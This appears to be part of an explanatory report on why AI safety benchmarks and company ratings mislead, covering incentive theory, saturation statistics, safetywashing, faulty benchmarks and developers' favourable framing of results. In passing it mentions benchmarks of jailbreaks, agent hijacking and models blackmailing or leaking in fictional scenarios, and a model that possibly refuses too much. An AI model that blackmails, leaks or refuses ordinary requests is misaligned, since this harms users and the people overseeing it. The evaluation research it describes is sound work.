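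Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a formula for the best level of reward. It reduces to B₁ − kB₂ when the worker is indifferent to risk and has one measured task and one unmeasured task. B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If an hour on alerts (unmeasured) is worth three times as much as an hour on reports (measured), the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so any positive reward for reports does harm.

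They suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could assign the reports to staff who never handle alerts. This would protect the investigators' time, though the two groups would still compete for the same budget.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to a benchmark designer and a developer that trains its model to score well. For a single item, the best weight is wx / (x + rs), where w is the social value of better performance, x is how readily the developer can improve performance, s is the random variation in the result and r is the developer's aversion to risk. If x, r and s are all 1, the best weight is half of w. If w is zero, the best weight is zero, however precisely the designer can measure the item.

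Most benchmarks give every item equal weight. Haupt and colleagues studied a set of common benchmarks using small research models and found that training on example answers was the easiest way to improve about half the items. Equal weights would therefore push developers towards that kind of training. The study's recommended weights wouldn't suit a safety rating, because the researchers based social value on which tasks workers want AI to do or help with. But a safety rating with equal weights also favours whatever is easiest to improve.

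### Scores close to the maximum

A benchmark can also stop separating models because they have become good at it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows, which they estimate from the best score so far. By their measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation.

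A benchmark score is an estimate, because another set of questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score of s on n questions. For a score of 97 per cent on 300 questions, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/300), or about 0.98 percentage points. For 98 per cent on the same number of questions, it is about 0.81 points.

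The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.98² + 0.81²), or about 1.3 points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, here about 2.5 points. The actual gap is one point, or three questions, so the evaluator cannot say which model is better. At this level, a one-point gap would need about 1,900 questions to be significant. Akhtar and colleagues' index is more conservative, because it replaces the number of questions, n, with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

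Comparing two models question by question is more sensitive, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for doing so. But even this method cannot separate scores of 97 and 98 per cent on 300 questions. The evidence for a difference is strongest when the better model correctly answers every question the other does, plus three more. Even then, if the two models were equally able, three disagreements would all favour the same model a quarter of the time.

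These calculations include only the chance variation from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that applied to the 97 per cent score, its real standard error would be between 1.6 and 2.5 points. The problem also affects scores that aren't near the maximum. In *evalci* (2026), a re-analysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

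Chance variation is smaller near the maximum than in the middle of the scale, where a score of 50 per cent on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points. Saturation occurs because the differences between models shrink even faster. In the P = T + G model, gaming increases the variance of G, while saturation reduces the variance of the part of the score that comes from T. If that variance falls from 1 to 0.05 and var(G) stays at 0.25, the correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.41 without any gaming.

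*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter, since it separates a model that scores 60 per cent from one that scores 97. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task. If every leading model scores 97 per cent on a valid test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the evaluator can't rank them but has good reason to think they all have it.

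### Changing risks and an unchanged test

A measure can drift even when no company changes its behavior in response to it. Suppose a test written in 2024 measures how often a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon. Two years later, much of the danger comes from agents working on the developer's own computers. The test may measure refusals as accurately as before, but refusals are now a smaller part of safety.

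If the correlation between the old and new kinds of safety is 0.5, and G is unrelated to either, the score's correlation with the new kind is 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45. That is slightly lower than the 0.5 correlation that gaming produced in the earlier example. If companies have also been gaming the score, the correlation falls to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Repeating the test would not expose this kind of drift, because the same models would get the same scores. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and let the conclusion lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the refusal test, one assumption might be that the developer doesn't let agents work unsupervised on its own systems. Evaluators can also rewrite the test, but then they can't compare the results with earlier years, as happened when Wan and colleagues rebuilt the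 Transparency Index checklist.

### When working on the score makes a company safer

Some measured acts make a company safer whatever its motive, which is a serious objection to treating every response to a rating as a problem. If a company starts paying outsiders to find ways around its AI model's safeguards purely to improve its grade, the outsiders still find flaws and the company can still fix them. In the model of T and P, the company has raised T, and P has risen with it.

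*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a scoring rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise the target on average, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. One example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to impress the employer also become more skilled. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled. The employer could see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

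The Institute's recommendations include acts of both kinds. It advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. This would change how the company controls risk, because executives could no longer release a model over the group's objection. The Institute also recommends publishing a whistleblowing policy, which protects staff only if managers follow it.

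A score based only on a sign of safety can still encourage improvement if the work that improves safety also makes the sign easier to produce. Miller and colleagues show this with a cause X, a target Y that depends on X, and a sign Z that depends on Y. The evaluator scores only Z, but people can work on X, Z or both. The average change in Y is −c, so Y rises if working on X makes Z easier to raise (negative c) and falls if it makes Z harder to raise (positive c).

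For example, an evaluator might rate developers on how detailed their public reports about safety incidents are, in order to encourage thorough investigation. Staff who have investigated an incident properly can write the report quickly, so the rating could lead to more investigations. But if staff can get a plausible report from a language model in an hour without investigating anything, the rating no longer has this effect.

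Working to raise a score makes a company safer if the measured act itself improves safety, or if doing the real safety work is the easiest way to earn the points. The safety gained must also exceed the safety lost from any unmeasured work the company gives up. Evaluators can sometimes make these conditions more likely by setting stricter requirements. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a decision-maker who expects manipulation and so sets a stricter threshold, which leads more people to improve instead of manipulating the measure. A rater might, for example, give credit for a bug bounty only after the company has paid someone for reporting a flaw and has fixed it.

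It is often hard to know whether the conditions hold. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes learning the causes by changing what the score rewards and observing whether outcomes improve as people respond. Evaluators could try this with frequent, visible failures, such as users getting past a model's safeguards, but not with catastrophes that have never happened.

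Even when a rating makes companies safer, it may become less useful for comparing them. If all nine companies in the Safety Index ran equally good bounty programmes, the industry would be safer, but they would all get the same mark on that indicator. The Institute wants to help the public distinguish genuine safety measures from empty commitments, as well as put pressure on companies, so the more fully companies respond to one indicator, the sooner it will need another.

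## Benchmarks that have stopped measuring safety

An outside evaluator needs a safety benchmark's scores to vary with how safely models behave. The scores can stop doing so because they track general ability instead, because the leading models all score near the maximum, or because the questions are faulty, have leaked into training data, or cover outdated risks.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

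A more capable model answers most kinds of question more accurately. If a safety test rewards accuracy, a developer can raise its model's score by training a bigger model, without doing any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, and describes a way to find the benchmarks that make this possible.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests. They calculated its Spearman rank correlation with scores on each safety benchmark, where higher meant safer, and treated anything below 0.4 as low. For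 comparison, the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
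| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with model ability. The figures are dated, since the strongest models in the study were from the Llama 3 70B generation. They still suggest that tests of what a model knows correlate with ability, while tests of what it tends to do often don't. The team warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

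The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better. Suppose model A is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Model B is right 95 per cent of the time but always gives its confidence as 100 per cent. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.05.

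The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, and lower is better. Model A scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and model B scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Model B gets the better score, despite its larger calibration error, because it is more accurate. In the study's data on chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

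A safety benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with ability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, whatever made it more accurate. But a rater who uses such a benchmark to compare companies will favor those with the most capable models and can't tell which of them did any safety work.

The figure of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list included QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI, but few raters would cite either as evidence that a company is safe. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to more than 50 billion. The correlations would probably be weaker among the leading companies' flagship models, which are much closer in ability.

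Strong negative correlations with capability are a problem for raters too. More capable models score worse on WMDP, which is why Ren and colleagues considered it safe from safetywashing. But the correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's, so an ordinary model's WMDP score gives a rater little information beyond its capability.

### Later tests of the same idea

*PropensityBench* (2025) supports the distinction between knowledge and tendencies. It defined safety as a low tendency towards unsafe behaviour, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the least safe. However, LMArena ratings are a loose measure of ability, and had a correlation of 0.62 with the capabilities score in the 2024 study.

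In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model records of what other agents did and has it decide whether each was unsafe. The team scored the answers in several ways. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of safe records that a model correctly identified correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 with the first nine models.

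R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct because 52.7 per cent of the test records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

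AgentHarm, another of the four, can make a weak model look safe. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and refusals don't enter the score. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score among 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. On R-Judge, it labelled only 4 per cent of the safe records as safe.

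When Wang and colleagues had only seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The December 2025 Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index also have only seven companies in common.

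Raters can't solve the problem by marking every capable model up or down. In the same study, a combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

### How designers justify their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether designers support the claim that a benchmark measures what it is named for. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded each with the same set of questions.

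In 78 per cent of the papers, the designers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.

These figures count what designers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its designers gave no evidence of it. The percentages are approximate, because when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. About 8 per cent of the benchmarks, or some 36, dealt with alignment (making a model behave as people intend). None of the papers is later than 2024.

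Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks were often meant to measure contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Suppose one designer counts a refusal to discuss drug doses as harmless, while another counts it as a failure to help someone at risk. A model that refuses would score well on the first designer's benchmark and badly on the second's, and more testing would not settle which score was right.

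### Scores that no longer separate the leaders

HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford University, is one of the few standard safety measures that cover many developers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it. In that range, the chance selection of questions can easily determine which of two models with neighbouring scores ranks higher.

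Safety tests based on normal use can miss weaknesses that deliberate attacks expose. The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how well models resist dangerous requests. Under normal use, most models rated "good" or "very good". In a trial version with deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, nearly every score dropped, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the models in the trial only by number, so a rater could not use the results to compare companies.

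### Faulty and leaked questions

The best-documented faults are in tests of ability. SWE-bench Verified, which developers report widely, measures whether a model can fix real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

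Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct but unexpected solutions, while memorization can raise it, because a model that remembers the published solution can pass even a faulty test. A very high score may therefore partly reflect memorization.

In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version.

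Neither benchmark measures safety, but both have advantages that most safety tests lack. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a mathematics problem has a definite answer. Developers also have a commercial reason to investigate lost points, and OpenAI's auditors examined problems that models failed. But a fault that lets unsafe answers pass a safety test raises everyone's score, so no developer has much reason to look for it. Errors in safety tests are therefore more likely to go uncorrected, though this does not show that safety tests contain as many errors as these benchmarks.

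Leaks also affect safety tests differently. A model that has trained on a published harmful request may refuse it but still comply when someone rewords it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), a successor to AIR-Bench 2024, offers some evidence of this. The 2024 benchmark is a set of requests that break government rules or company policies. The researchers used language models to rewrite those requests, then tested 14 models on both versions with the same AI judge.

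On the English requests, the average safety score fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, moving it from fourth place to ninth, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed. Some models may have learned to refuse the old wording. But the new set also covers additional risks, and half its requests include an appeal to authority, which could make them more persuasive.

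### Yesterday's risks

AIR-Bench 2024 divides harmful requests into 314 kinds of risk. *AIR-BENCH Live* found 21 more in laws and official guidance from 2024 to 2026, including autonomous cyberattacks and theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). A rater who used the 2024 version had no score for either. The new version can also lag, since it adds a risk only after an official body has written about it.

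Adding topics to a test does not change the kind of behaviour it measures. AIR-Bench measures only whether a model refuses a written request, not how months of conversation affect a lonely user. Stanford HAI points out that most AI safety frameworks leave out harm from a person's relationship with a chatbot.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests, a part of HELM Safety that covers self-harm and abuse. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which families claim that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. The claims are unproven and some concern earlier models, so they don't contradict the score. But the test consists of single requests, so it is a poor way to detect harm that builds up over many conversations.

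### The benchmarks behind the Safety Index's grades

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, four of the nine indicators for Current Harms are benchmark results, which the Future of Life Institute collected from public sources in May:

- TrustLLM, from January 2024, combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Its items test, for example, whether a model invents facts or leaks private data.
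- AIR-Bench 2024, from July 2024, has 5,694 harmful requests, and a model earns points by refusing them.
- HELM Safety, from November 2024, combines direct requests for harmful help, attempts to get around safeguards, questions that probe social bias, and a test of whether a model balances helpfulness against harmlessness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard, from 2025, averages six tests. In some of them, attackers try to hijack an agent, experts' virology questions call for a refusal, or the model comes under pressure to lie.

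The table shows the results and the grades that the Index's reviewers gave for the whole domain. Lower is better only on the dashboard.

| Company and model | TrustLLM | AIR-Bench | HELM Safety | Dashboard | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 34.8 | B− |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 57.7 | C |
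| Meta, Muse Spark | none | none | none | none | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 54.5 | C− |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 56.3 | C− |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 60.2 | D− |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 69.3 | F |

The models were much newer than most of the tests. DeepSeek released V4 after 11 April 2026, so it was at most seven weeks old when the Institute collected the last results. The version number of Mistral's model suggests a December 2025 release. TrustLLM was already 28 months old, AIR-Bench 22 and HELM Safety 18. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge most of the answers in HELM Safety, and they may miss danger in an answer more sophisticated than any they could write.

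Some of the most capable models are missing from public benchmark tables. The Institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but the scores in Anthropic's column come from Opus 4.7. If a developer releases its most dangerous model only to selected users, a public benchmark table may contain no evidence about that model.

TrustLLM barely distinguishes between the companies. Seven of the eight scores lie between 0.57 and 0.62, well below the maximum of 1, so saturation is not the cause.

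AIR-Bench gives no credit for answering harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would score 1. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest score, 0.94, but it also has the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that balances helpfulness against harmlessness. No other model scored below 0.75 on XSTest. This may be because GLM 5.1 refuses too much.

HELM Safety's results contain signs of technical faults. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, the test of social bias, and Mistral scored 0.14. Each BBQ question has three answer choices, so a model that guessed would get about a third right. BBQ's scoring accepts only exact matches, and both models may have lost points because of how they formatted their answers.

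Gemini's printed average of 0.87 is correct only if BBQ is left out. With BBQ, it would be 0.70. Mistral's average of 0.67 includes BBQ and would be 0.81 without it. That would put Mistral ahead of Z.ai, whose average falls to 0.77 on the other four tests.

Gemini's AIR-Bench average is printed as 0.77, but its four part scores are all between 0.81 and 0.85, so this average must also be wrong if the part scores are right. In both cases, Gemini's printed average is the same as xAI's, so someone may have copied a figure into the wrong column.

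The dashboard is the best protected against safetywashing. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the researchers behind the 2024 study work, chose tests on which scores don't automatically improve with ability. Its averages still need to be read carefully, because Alibaba's covers only five of the six tests. Alibaba has no result for the test in which attackers try to manipulate an agent. If it had done as badly on that test as DeepSeek, which scored 90.9 (higher is worse), its average would be 62.1 and it would fall from fifth place to seventh.

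Benchmark scores alone do not determine the grades. Grok matches Gemini on three of the four benchmarks and scores better on the dashboard, but xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers also had other evidence and chose their own weights. This limits the damage one bad benchmark can do, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how much these scores affected any grade.

### Whether a benchmark score is a floor

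The Future of Life Institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because its evidence probably understates the harm AI does. "Floor" could mean either that real harm is at least as bad as the benchmarks suggest, or that a model is at least as safe as its score suggests.

On the first reading, every lost point would have to represent real harm. Gemini's zero on BBQ probably doesn't, and neither does a point a model loses for being too cautious. A company's product may also have filters that the tested version lacks, in which case users see less harm than the benchmark score would indicate.

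The second reading fails more seriously. Alibaba's Qwen has the highest HELM Safety score, 0.98, but it scored 99.5 on the dashboard's virology test, which consists of hazardous questions that experts think a model should refuse. Lower is better on that test, so Qwen apparently answered almost all of the questions. Someone who took 0.98 as a floor for Qwen's safety would badly underestimate this danger.

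A score can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on AIR-Bench 2024 in the Institute's table but 1.00 on the same benchmark in *AIR-BENCH Live*, though the two teams used different judges. *AIR-BENCH Live* attributes the perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the new version entirely to OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, which blocked every request before it reached the model. A filter that works is a real safeguard, but a perfect score produced by a filter doesn't show what the model would do if someone got past the filter or stole the weights.

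A benchmark result is better treated as an upper limit on a safety grade than as a lower one, at least when the questions are sound. If a model answers hazardous virology questions, a rater knows it has this weakness and can limit the grade accordingly. Refusals show only that the model refused those questions in that set-up.

### How few developers report safety benchmarks

Raters depend on leaderboards partly because developers publish so few comparable results. Stanford HAI looked for results that developers had published for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine benchmarks of ability and nine of responsible AI, a category that covers safety, fairness and truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for ability but only five of 63 for responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four of the seven models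 had none.

Developers test safety internally, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, but they rarely publish the results on benchmarks that others also use. A missing score may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran a different one, or disliked the result. Raters can often check a developer's capability scores against its competitors' scores and an independent run, but the only safety score available is often from an outside leaderboard. Meta's Muse Spark had no score on any of the four leaderboards that the Safety Index uses.

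## How a company's own account steers the evaluator

Developers publish few safety results that outsiders can compare, so raters and reviewers depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. In management framing, a company chooses its evidence, wording and comparisons so that readers reach a favourable conclusion.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of how well its model resists misuse, and the model does badly on three. If the developer publishes only the other seven, it is selecting results. If it compares those seven scores with those of last year's weaker model instead of a competitor's, it is choosing the comparison. If it concludes that the model is safe when the tests were too easy to expose a serious weakness, it is overstating the evidence. And if it lists "monitoring of all use" among its safeguards when it has only promised to start next spring, it is presenting a commitment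 as current practice.

A company can frame its results favorably without being dishonest. People who write safety reports usually know the system well, and they naturally present the evidence that convinced them. Their conclusion may be right, but even an innocent preference for good results can distort a report. If a model is equally good at ten tests and its scores differ only by chance, the best five will average about 0.74 standard deviations above its true level. A rater who sees only those five will overrate the model, even though every published number is accurate.

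### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs how the company reached that conclusion.

Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the model could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it inferred that the model could not automate those either. Most of the company's own autonomy tests were saturated and could no longer rule out the ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

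The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

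In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

| | Below 50% | Some other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
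| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up messages | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the risk report presented them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

A careful reader could have found part of this without METR's help, because Anthropic had mentioned the five dissenting answers in the model's system card, but a rater who read only the risk report would have seen a unanimous result.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 49 per cent would both have chosen "<50%". If all 15 had privately thought 40 per cent, which is not a very low chance, the results would have been the same. Surveying more people would not have helped. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

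Fifteen matching answers are weaker evidence than they appear, although METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If 18 per cent of a company's staff held the opposite view, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

The follow-up messages could correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic did not follow up with the 11 people who gave the reassuring answer. Some of them may also have misread the question. METR found no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

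The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a danger level in the company's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could nudge people to play down the model's abilities, but it did not consider it improper to tell staff what the survey was for.

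METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, even if the questions were neutral. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer. The trial suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff could also be far from the truth, though it gives no reason to think that they underestimated AI, since the programmers overestimated it.

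Anthropic's reasoning after the survey also had gaps. It gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this likely but lacked the expertise to check it for biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic had also ruled out only full automation. If AI ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction, research could still speed up enormously and carry many of the same risks.

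### A sound conclusion on other evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had automated any of them. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. From the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion.

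Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The company was right about the danger but had not shown it, and an evaluator has reason to record both facts. Well-informed staff would have given the same reassuring answer if Anthropic had asked them the same question about a model with a 40 per cent chance of replacing a researcher.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The original, which METR advises readers to use, covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April 2026. In it, METR counts the missing answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

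The updated version takes into account two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. One was to state that a respondent had never directly answered. The other was to restore the word "modest", which the survey used to describe the software improvements but the risk report left out. Without it, a reader could think staff had ruled out replacing a researcher even after major improvements.

In the updated version, METR reports no issues with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and the appendix. The verdict is the same in both versions because correcting the count does not turn "below 50 per cent" into "very low".

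The review went further than any rater could, but it still depended on the company's cooperation. In 2025, after an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR said it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

### Test results without an argument

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a broader complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) about how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported tests for dangerous abilities. The companies published scores and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion. Many of the scores looked high, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

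One of his examples was OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI still placed the model below its threshold for highly dangerous models, and did not say what score would have put it above. He also argued that companies' tests failed to bring out their models' full abilities, and that companies published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

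Without a stated cut-off, a company can interpret any result as reassuring. If a model scores 30 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the company can point out that it fails most of the time. If the next model scores 80 per cent, the company can say that answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. Both statements may be reasonable, but if the company accepts both, no score on the test would lead it to conclude that a model is dangerous.

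A company could reply that it has further evidence that it cannot safely publish, particularly about weapons. METR's review partly supports this reply, because Anthropic's private material did make it more likely that the risk was low, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. One case does not show how often this would be true elsewhere, and a rater with no private access cannot tell a company that is withholding good evidence from one that has none.

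### Wording near a threshold

The exact wording of a conclusion matters most when a result is close to a threshold at which the company has promised to act. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed, which was its threshold, although its private central estimate was just below double.

The public statement had some support. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence it saw was ambiguous, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

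METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because the estimate was so uncertain and close to the threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading her colleagues' findings from the autumn, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi reproduces her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

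### Two scores for one model

A developer can also influence readers by choosing which comparisons to make. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the environments. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

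OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is true only of the higher of the model's two scores. Each score came from a different harness, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model works on a task. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The other, which produced the higher score, used features OpenAI designed to manage context, the information a model has available as it works. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation treats the standard harness's score, 62.7 per cent, as the like-for-like figure.

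Both scores are real, and which one an evaluator should use depends on the question. To compare Astra with a competitor's model, an evaluator needs scores for both on the standard harness. If the evaluator used Astra's 99.9 per cent instead, the gap between the models would partly reflect OpenAI's software. That higher score is the better guide to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own tools.

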